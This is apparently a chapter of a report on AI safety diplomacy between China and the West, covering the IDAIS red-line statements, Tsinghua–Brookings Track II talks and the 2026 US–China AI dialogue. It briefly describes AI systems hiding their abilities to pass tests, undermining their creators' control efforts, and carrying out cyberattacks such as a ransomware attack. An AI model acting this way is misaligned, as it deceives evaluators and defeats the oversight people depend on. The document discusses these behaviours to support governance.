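The ban on deception protects the other four, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass any test for the rest. Most of the lines concern what a system *could* do, so a developer would cross the line on cyberattack by building a model capable of one, even if nobody ever used it that way. This standard is demanding, but words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave plenty of room to argue that a particular model meets it.

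To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted each country to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would then adopt matching rules, and their developers' right to sell abroad would depend on an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe through rigorous tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Mathematical proofs would suit Yao best, but they are the furthest from what anyone can currently do with a large language model.

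The word "approval" in the first red line also needed more work. A manager who signs off on a month of automated research without understanding it has in a sense approved it, but hardly controls it. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) returned to this red line in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, the clearest case of a line from a statement leading to joint research. The paper proposed minimum safeguards for AI that takes over the work of AI research. Six of the 13 authors worked in China, at Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan and Tsinghua, and four worked at the Safe AI Forum.

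The participants had changed a great deal since the Oxford dialogue. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, 13 of them from China. Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed for the first time, as did Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* lists Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, among the executives. It reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but does not name them or any ministry. A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement"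 of the forum and its outcomes.

The Chinese government plausibly endorses the forum, since senior officials in Beijing are unlikely to meet a group of foreign scientists unless the meeting was planned. It would take much stronger evidence to show that the government also endorses the outcomes. An official can support international cooperation without wanting foreign auditors to decide whether Chinese models may be sold overseas, and no ministry is known to have adopted that proposal.

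### Venice: how to enforce a red line

The third meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, in partnership with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Participants focused on how to enforce the red lines, a question the Beijing group had mostly left open. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made three proposals.

They first asked each country to set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI emergencies. An international body would coordinate these authorities, which would report incidents to one another, prepare contingency plans and agree on "tripwires".

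The next proposal was a system of safety cases. Experts would set an early-warning threshold below each red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. A government could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks could shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions the safety case covered. The yellow lines in the Shanghai framework serve a similar purpose to the early-warning thresholds.

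The remaining proposal was for research on verification, meaning ways for one government to check another's claims about its AI without learning all its secrets. The signatories mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. This research matters most for any agreement between China and the United States, because neither is likely to limit its AI development just because the other promises to do the same.

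The magazine Futurism found the statement strong on what to do but "relatively vague" about the risks. The text alone is open to that criticism, but its signatories refer readers to the Beijing red lines, which are fairly specific about the harms.

IDAIS lists 31 signatories to its Venice statement, 11 of them from China. The list leaves out Zhang Ya-Qin, but FAR.AI's page marks him as a signatory and Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) names him among those who convened in Venice, so the number of Chinese signatories is probably 12. Five of the 31 listed signatories are staff of the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI. The scientists presented the statement to a group of policymakers and to Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, but the organisers' account doesn't mention any Chinese officials.

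### Shanghai: evidence of deception

The series returned to China from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before the World AI Conference opened. Hinton then spoke at the conference, as Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports. The Safe AI Forum's partners were Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads.

Earlier statements had mostly warned about what future systems might do. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after release. They also wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

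This meeting had the most Chinese signatories, 15 out of 32, and included people closer to government than before. Wei Kai and Hu Naying both work at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and both hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed for the first time, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun. Fu Jie, by then at Shanghai AI Laboratory, was also a new signatory. He had told Sixth Tone in early 2024 that he could not fund more safety research.

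Zhou Bowen, that laboratory's director, was among the prominent attendees but is not on the list of signatories. He may have had a mundane reason, such as missing the final session, but attendance alone does not establish support.

After the technical discussions, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives and presented their statement. As in Beijing, the organisers did not name the officials or executives. The published account has less detail about their reaction than the Beijing account and does not mention whether they were enthusiastic.

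### London: a warning with a date

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with the misuse of AI. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Heide took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March to discuss AI safety, and lists Yao and Zhang among the declaration's signatories.

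Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院, published the full text in both languages. In it, the signatories forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They count individuals and criminal groups as non-state actors, and use "state-level" to mean abilities that until recently only governments had, or that took a government's resources to acquire. Far more people, they say, can now carry out attacks that once required a well-resourced attacker, such as shutting down hospitals, water supplies, power grids or air traffic control.

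The signatories reason that such an attack requires someone to find a flaw in widely used software, write code that exploits it, and adapt that code to each target. This used to take a skilled team weeks. They say frontier systems can now complete such programming work in hours and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, so less skilled people can carry out attacks, and each of them can attack many targets at once. The signatories concluded that "some damage is now likely", but that fast action could still keep it from reaching the scale of a whole society.

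The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability above which a model would be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They wanted these thresholds to be legally binding rather than voluntary. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could repair software before attackers got hold of the model, and developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous abilities. The signatories considered a delay especially important for models with open weights.

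The signatories thought the biological danger was growing more slowly but could be worse. They wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and graded oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. For open models, they recommended filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, though they admitted this would not work for long on its own.

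The one-year forecast ends in April 2027 and will be difficult to score, because the signatories did not specify which state-level abilities they meant or how little capacity counts as "minimal". Early evidence is consistent with the forecast but does not prove that an unskilled amateur can now do what a state can. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a similar warning about AI and cyber defences: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (reported in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly cyber threat reports issue 19* describes an AI agent that conducted a ransomware attack from beginning to end.

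By September, Washington wanted to talk to Beijing about monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Intelligence agencies were giving the same warning, so London need not have prompted this.

### How the demands changed

| Meeting | Main danger | Central demand | Signatories from China |
|---|---|---|---|
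| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Register and audit advanced models | 4 of 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Self-improving, power-seeking or deceptive AI; weapons and cyberattacks | Five red lines, with market access as the penalty | 13 of 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Safety cases, emergency plans and verification | 11 of 31, or 12 with Zhang Ya-Qin |
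| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its makers | Red lines that outsiders can verify | 15 of 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattack and biological misuse by non-state actors | Testing, delayed release and controlled access | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them |

The proposals became more practical over time but less specific about money. In 2023 the signatories wanted red lines without naming any, and by 2026 they recommended particular programming languages that prevent common security flaws. The signatories in Oxford and Beijing asked for a third of research budgets. Those in Venice asked for "a significant fraction" of global spending, and those in London asked governments for sustained funding without proposing a share.

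The dialogues' focus shifted from loss of control to misuse almost entirely at the London meeting. Three of the five Beijing red lines concern the behaviour of AI systems themselves, and the Shanghai meeting dealt almost entirely with that subject. The London signatories mention loss of control mainly as one of the "broader" risks still to come. An obvious reason is that the cyber danger had become urgent. Another may be diplomatic, since China and the United States both have reason to fear terrorists and criminals with state-level weapons.

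The London signatories limited their agreement to non-state actors, which left out governments' own use of AI for hacking, one of the subjects on which Beijing and Washington trust each other least. The Chinese text makes this limit explicit by defining a non-state actor as one that acts without a government's authorisation. A group that included people close to both governments would probably not have agreed on anything broader.

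None of the five groups settled who decides that a red line has been crossed, and the question has since become practical. In Beijing the signatories wanted no system to be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later in London, many of the same people reported that frontier models could already perform offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, which gave them grounds to ask whether a system had reached that point. Yet the London text never mentions the red lines, which can fall out of use just as the technology reaches them if nobody is responsible for monitoring them.

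The signatories also did not say what should happen to a country that refuses to take part, or how to apply a shutdown order to an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The second question is especially awkward for the Chinese signatories because several leading Chinese developers release their models openly.

### The comparison with Pugwash

In the Beijing statement, the signatories recalled that scientists and governments had worked together "in the depths of the Cold War" to help avert nuclear catastrophe. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others and brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with Pugwash, and links the Pugwash conferences to several arms-control agreements and the 1995 Nobel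 Peace Prize. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the magazine is not a neutral source on IDAIS.

The comparison is accurate about the method. In both cases, eminent scientists from rival powers met privately, agreed on technical points and took them to their governments. Scientists can sometimes do this when diplomats can't, because nobody has to treat what they say as an official offer.

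The nuclear comparison is weaker for the technology. Governments owned the bombs, and a treaty between a few of them could cover almost every warhead in the world. But private companies build most frontier AI, and anyone can copy an open model. Nuclear tests also shake the ground, which lets other countries detect the larger ones from far away. Nobody has an equally good way to detect a secret training run, as the Venice signatories in effect admitted when they called for research on verification.

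If the IDAIS founders are right about the pace of AI, copying Pugwash would also be too slow, even if it worked. Eight years passed between the 1955 manifesto and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests, and it took the Cuban missile crisis to add urgency. Historians can still argue about how much credit belongs to scientists and how much to frightened leaders. The IDAIS founders are in their third year, and their latest forecast covers only twelve months.

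### Whom the signatories speak for

It is unclear how many Chinese researchers agree with these statements. Across the first four meetings, 25 people from Chinese institutions signed at least one. Seven of them have posts at Tsinghua, and many of the others came from BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, all state-linked. Signatories also came from companies including Zhipu, ByteDance, StepFun and the AI security firm RealAI. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei signed, and Zhang Ya-Qin had left Baidu years before he signed.

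The organisers also choose whom to invite. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing about the red lines. He was surely right about the participants, but scientists who already worry about AI will tend to agree with each other, and a sceptical engineer from a large company might not have been there.

Concern about AI safety extends beyond the signatories. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo as three prominent scientists who have been especially vocal about safety, and only Huang appears on any of the four lists of signatories. Because the three were chosen for being outspoken, they can't show what the typical Chinese researcher thinks.

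IDAIS was never meant to survey opinion, and because academics carry weight in Chinese policy debates, the views of Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying may matter more to officials than a survey of a thousand engineers would. Singer and colleagues argue that the presence of senior Chinese figures at international forums made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China. Their examples are the Bletchley summit and the 2023 statement on extinction, but a meeting that puts the same people in front of Chinese officials could well have the same effect.

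The other complaint, that the statements bind nobody, is true. Signatories don't even seem firmly committed to arguing for the same things on their own. Zhang Ya-Qin signed the demand that at least a third of research budgets go to safety in October 2023 and again in March 2024. That July, at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai, he suggested 10 per cent. He may have changed his mind, or thought a third unrealistic for a Chinese business audience.

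Zhang Peng of Zhipu, now Z.AI, signed the red lines in Beijing, and two months later the company made the Seoul commitments. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. *Individual Signatories*, from the later Global Call for AI Red Lines, includes both Tang and Tse among the initial names. The leaders' signatures may well have made it easier for Zhipu to join a public pledge, but the company still missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

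Defenders of the dialogues can argue that only governments can make binding rules, and that statements like these give officials wording that experts on both sides have already accepted. The ITU credits such unofficial statements with informing official talks. That is a reasonable role, but it is hard to trace any official wording to the Oxford or Venice meetings because the same scientists also advise governments directly.

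### A foreign organiser with Chinese founders

IDAIS has two Chinese founders, and two of its five meetings took place in China. But the Safe AI Forum issues the invitations and publishes the statements, and the forum's leaders are not part of any Chinese institution. Silicon UK describes the series as supported by a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Counting IDAIS as a Chinese organisation like Concordia AI would therefore be misleading.

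China's law on overseas NGOs gives foreign organisers good reason to find Chinese partners. The Safe AI Forum worked with BAAI in Beijing and with Yao's institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai. These partners could also help bring in senior officials, which a small foreign charity would struggle to do alone.

A foreign base also affects how people receive the statements. Western governments may trust a text more if no Chinese ministry paid for the meeting, but Chinese officials who dislike a proposal can call it a foreign idea, especially if it is as intrusive as an international audit of Chinese rules. Yao and Xue Lan have since helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, where they can make the same arguments from inside a Chinese institution.

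## Tsinghua University's unofficial talks with Americans and the official talks that followed

Fu Ying had been discussing military AI with Americans for more than four years when she signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which she chairs, runs these talks with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and talks like these Track II. Track II participants hold no government office, though many used to, and officials often know what they discuss. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams met 14 times between October 2019 and February 2026. Over the same period the Chinese and American governments held only one official dialogue on AI, which went badly.

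### An American request and foreign money

Fu was China's ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, then a vice foreign minister, and later chaired the foreign affairs committee of the national legislature. She recalls joining Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for a discussion of AI in Beijing in November 2019.

The idea for the dialogue came from the American side, according to Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS. At Brookings' January 2025 webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, she recalled Brookings staff approaching Fu after a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said Brookings proposed it because people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, but the two sides barely communicated about it. He feared that each would rush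 unsafe systems into service because it assumed the other was doing so. He also hoped that rules for AI would develop as he thought rules for nuclear weapons had, beginning between two superpowers and then spreading.

The teams met for a day in Beijing that October, in Munich in February 2020 and by video in October 2020. They kept the meetings confidential until December 2020, when *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described them in a pair of essays. John Allen was then president of Brookings and had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan.

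Two private foundations paid for the meetings: the Berggruen Institute, which later co-hosted the scientists' dialogue in Venice, and Minderoo, founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. Tsinghua was an equal partner in convening the talks but, as far as anyone has disclosed, not their main funder.

Colin Kahl took over the American delegation after serving as under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. By 2025 the American side also included Tucker Hamilton, who once ran AI testing for the US Air Force, and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic. Xiao said her side could draw on nearly 30 experts, though not all came to every meeting.

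### From weapons to loss of control

At first the teams discussed only military AI. They asked which targets AI weapons should never attack, how much human oversight the weapons need, what data developers may train them on, and what the two countries should do about international rules. Fu thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unachievable and preferred to apply existing law. The Chinese experts proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that rules could specify the human role at each level.

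By the end of 2020, both teams had agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and should operate under "appropriate" human oversight or control. The word "appropriate" is vague enough that it could arguably cover an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a machine's list.

Ryan Hass, director of Brookings' China centre, and Kahl reported a more specific agreement in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings, April 2024). The two teams now held that people must keep control of, and responsibility for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not exclude AI from the rest of the nuclear system, where Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban unrealistic, in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*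 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). AI could still help to detect an incoming missile, and a false alarm could mislead the person who makes the decision.

The teams also found that they were using the same words for different things, so they began a glossary. Each side gave its own definition of a term, and the two then compared them. They did not try to merge the definitions, because a compromise vague enough for both to accept would have hidden the disagreement. They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", in Munich in February 2024, using definitions from documents that the two governments had already published. Dong Ting of CISS said that even "meaningful human control" was more useful as a way to find out where the two sides differed than as a phrase to agree on.

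War games helped participants address subjects that were too sensitive to discuss directly. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the games, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, without revealing which country owned it. At some meetings Chinese and American players sat on the same team and tried to stop the accident from becoming a war. In the early rounds the two sides also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole valued the memos highly because he thought it was harder to justify cutting corners on safety once a rival had shown in writing that it understood the dangers.

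The teams began discussing catastrophic risks later than Concordia AI and the scientists' dialogues did. They first compared terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" at the twelfth round, in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). They exchanged 20 terms and each defined nine of them, which CISS published that March in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025). They took up "loss of control" in Dubai that November and the misuse of AI by non-state actors in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

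Chinese doubts about AGI may explain part of the delay. At the January 2025 webinar, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, said he did not believe that current methods would lead to AGI. Xiao added that Chinese experts were arguing fiercely over the question.

### How an expert's idea might reach a minister

R. David Edelman of MIT, a former official who takes part in the talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they are useful because officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of every issue. Outsiders can do that work, he said, and governments can take what they like, with "total deniability" if an idea proves embarrassing.

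In principle, unofficial talks can first help a government learn what the other side means by its terms. Negotiators who know how the other side uses "autonomy" are less likely to waste a meeting on a misunderstanding. The glossaries are public, but it is not known whether any negotiator has used one.

Experts can also test a proposal before a government risks its reputation on it. The best example is the nuclear principle, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in Lima in November 2024, at least seven months after the experts had agreed on it. Kahl told the webinar that his team was proud of this, and Forrest gave some of the credit to the glossary. The order of events is documented, but the claim that the talks influenced the governments is an inference by people with a stake in the project. The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear policy, so only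 China's agreement needs explaining. American officials may have learned from the talks that Beijing could accept such a sentence, which is a reasonable guess without an account from the Chinese side.

Sun suggests using the same route again to extend the principle from nuclear arms to other strategic weapons. Track II experts would first work out which weapons it would cover.

The remaining link is people, and most of the documented moves are from government into the dialogue. Fu, Allen, Kahl and Hamilton all left government service before they joined. They have valuable contacts in government, but there is no published account of anyone moving from the dialogue into an official delegation on AI. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, comes closest to a current link on the Chinese side. He briefed the participants on China's AI sector over dinner in Munich in 2025. He could easily have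 briefed officials in Beijing about the Americans too, but there is no public evidence that he did.

### Geneva, 2024

In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to open an official channel on AI. Brookings experts warned in *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* that without common objectives the channel might become another forum for a "ritual airing of grievances".

The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and goals. The Biden administration did not hold another. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises both governments to send senior officials together with real technical experts next time.

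A separate group of well-connected Americans and Chinese was holding its own unofficial talks on AI in Thailand at the same time (DefenseScoop, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). CISS also has a dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment, and the two discussed AI in April 2025. With several unofficial channels open at once, it is hard to credit any one of them with an official decision.

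### The official talks of 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and met Xi in Busan that autumn, where both sides spoke of continuing to cooperate on AI. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had prepared the visit, and his officials announced beforehand that the leaders would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", as Hass and Chan noted in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*.

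Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) repeated the phrase. It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

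Xi visited Washington that week. On the morning of their summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). The White House nevertheless announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, and would hold the next round of discussions by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

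On 10 November Bessent said that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in part. The two presidents met there on 19 November and discussed AI. By early December, however, there was no good evidence that the two governments had held the promised round of the dialogue as a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

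The two governments also gave different accounts of Shenzhen. In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced an agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described it more narrowly, as a rule that a person should be involved in launching any major military operation. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had started the operation. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to stay under human control but includes neither military pledge.

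### Did the experts prepare the ground?

A commentary in China-US Focus credits unofficial dialogues with "laying an important foundation" for official ones. The dates fit this claim.

| Subject | Tsinghua–Brookings participants | The two governments |
|---|---|---|
| An official dialogue on AI | Fu and Allen call for one, December 2020 | Biden and Xi endorse one, November 2023 |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed by April 2024 | Biden and Xi agree, November 2024 |
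| Misuse by non-state actors | A shared concern by December 2020; a main topic in February 2026 | A topic for the Beijing summit, May 2026 |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Xiao calls for better channels before the Beijing summit | Announced in September 2026 |
| Human oversight of military AI | Agreed by December 2020 | Bessent reports an agreement, November 2026; Xinhua does not |

The experts raised each subject before the officials did, but this is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems. People who meet 14 times to discuss AI and security will raise most subjects before two presidents do. Other people were also raising these subjects. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposed a standing forum modelled on an existing one for military safety at sea, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system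 in the same week that Bessent proposed his.

The official talks in Geneva are hard to reconcile with the view that the unofficial talks prepared the official ones. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams had by then been meeting for more than four years, partly to make official talks easier. If the delegations still arrived with different agendas, the experts' work either had not reached them or had not helped.

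The rival explanation for the official talks in 2026 is that leaders were frightened by the threat of AI cyberattacks and needed something to announce at their summits. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before the Beijing summit, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment wrote that such models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had urged American banks to prepare for attacks. Over the summer, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions this incident in its account of the September talks. Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue.

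This second explanation accounts better for the timing of the official talks and for who attended them. The participants in Fu and Kahl's talks are specialists in defence and diplomacy, while Bessent and He are economic officials who included AI in their trade talks. Hass, who has every reason to promote Track II, also named cyber threats as the issue that most worried the two governments. There is little sign that the unofficial talks caused the 2026 meetings, but they may well have influenced what officials said once they had decided to meet, especially on nuclear weapons.

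### Who gains from talking?

Hass has heard doubts about Track II inside and outside government. One obvious American worry is that China learns more from the talks than it gives away. The glossaries carry little risk of this, because their first definitions were already public. War games could reveal more. Schneider remarked that each side's choice of scenarios revealed what it feared most, and a Chinese player could learn something from how a former Air Force official reacts in a simulated crisis.

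Americans may also have had more to learn. Schneider pointed out that Washington had published its policies on military AI while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made a similar argument for official talks, calling them "how we get visibility into where China is going" at an event covered in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She added that a country that stays away cannot understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument is persuasive in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say less at the next meeting.

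The other complaint is that the talks improve Beijing's image. Roytburg observed that Xi's language about human control let China appear the responsible party in September, while Trump dismissed new guardrails. Participants from CISS also sometimes sound like their government. In an essay before the Beijing summit, Xiao wrote that China had repeatedly shown it was open to dialogue and asked Washington for "a shift in mindset", but made no similar request of Beijing.

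The United States can gain from the talks even if they also improve China's image, provided that the incident channel works. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November the governments had not made public who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to require a warning, or what happens after a warning arrives. MacCarthy and Schonander propose limiting the dialogue to shared technical risks and excluding export controls, which would make it harder for either side to trade a safety warning for access to chips. Keeping export controls out may be difficult while the same two officials are also negotiating tariffs.

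## Concordia AI's work with foreign summits, scientists and laboratories

Concordia AI also takes part in meetings that others organise. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, can speak at a foreign summit or at an American laboratory without committing the Chinese government to anything, because Concordia AI isn't part of any ministry. For the same reason, his listeners can't be sure how much of the government agrees with him.

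### Bletchley, Seoul and after

Tse attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 as a guest and handed out a report there. He addressed the ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024, to which the organisers had invited ten academic and civil-society organisations. Concordia AI published a lightly edited transcript of his remarks.

Tse told the ministers to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious danger before the proof is complete. He said governments should first agree on red lines, and suggested starting from the Bletchley Declaration and the five red lines that scientists had signed in Beijing two months earlier. An international network should then test models continuously for early signs that they were approaching a red line. If a model crossed a threshold, agreed protocols would take effect, such as compulsory safety research and human oversight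 until the system was proven safe.

The session showcased the work of national AI safety institutes, and China did not have one. Tse asked for a network that covered every major centre of AI development and admitted, as well as the institutes, "other organizations working on safety testing from a public good perspective". These would have included CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, whose tests Concordia AI cites in a note to the speech.

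Tse's evidence for university research was weaker. He said several academic laboratories in China were studying whether models could act on their own or assist dangerous science. Concordia AI's note gives two papers as examples, but four of the five institutions that produced one of them are American, Canadian or Swiss.

Concordia AI's later risk framework, monitoring platform and draft report on emergency response each follow up on part of the Seoul speech. The ministers had no obligation to act on the speech's proposals, but Concordia AI could pursue them in China with local partners.

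Public sources on later summits mostly record only that Concordia AI attended. It went to the UN's Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024 and signed the Manhattan Declaration, a statement about the scientific understanding of AI, according to a post listed by Reletter, a newsletter directory. It also took part in the Paris summit in February 2025.

### Chinese contributions to the International AI Safety Report

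Ministers in Seoul also discussed the interim version of what is now the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that governments at Bletchley had agreed to support. Kwan Yee Ng, who manages Concordia AI's international work, was in its writing group.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Writers draft it from published research, senior advisers comment, and a panel of government nominees reviews the drafts. AIGI says that 75 experts oversee the work and that the report's supporters include the United Nations and the European Union. Governments can object to a sentence but can't remove it, because the independent experts have the final say.

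Ng again helped write the first full edition, published in January 2025. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers, and Zeng Yi sat on the panel of government nominees. Bengio already knew Yao and Zhang well because they had helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A writer probably affects the details more than an adviser does, because writers choose which studies to cite, and one who reads Chinese can find work that her colleagues would miss.

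Tse's one specific criticism of the interim report in Seoul was that its section on dangerous science covered only biology. He wanted it to include chemistry and other safety-critical fields. The January 2025 edition has a section on biological and chemical attacks. Other reviewers may well have asked for the same change, so it would be wrong to credit Tse alone. Still, this is a rare case in which a request from Concordia AI can be compared with a later change in an international text.

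The writers can use only public evidence, and Chinese companies have released little of it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. CAICT makes the shortage worse by withholding the names of the models it tests. Chinese researchers publish a great deal in English about how they build models, so foreign readers learn far more about what these models can do than about how safe they are.

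The second edition came out in February 2026, with Bengio still as chair. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article for the state-run *China Daily*, Xu (2026) covered a seminar on the report at a Washington think tank and stressed the need for stronger international coordination. This theme suits Beijing, which wants a larger part in writing global rules. Still, a shared report gives Chinese and American officials a common set of findings to argue about, which a document produced in either capital would not.

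### The autumn 2026 visit to the United States

Politico reported on 18 November 2026 that Concordia AI had briefed American AI laboratories, and other outlets drew on the report. Maxwell wrote the fullest summary, for the San Francisco news site SFist.

In October a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Concordia AI also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. Tse and Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of a coordinated international effort to slow the development of more powerful systems. Google DeepMind had joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

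Tse told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that he had consulted for OpenAI around 2019, when it was deciding how to release GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI published the model in stages because it feared misuse. Tse had also presented his research at Google DeepMind in London. These contacts help explain why an organisation with few publicly named staff was listened to at a leading AI laboratory.

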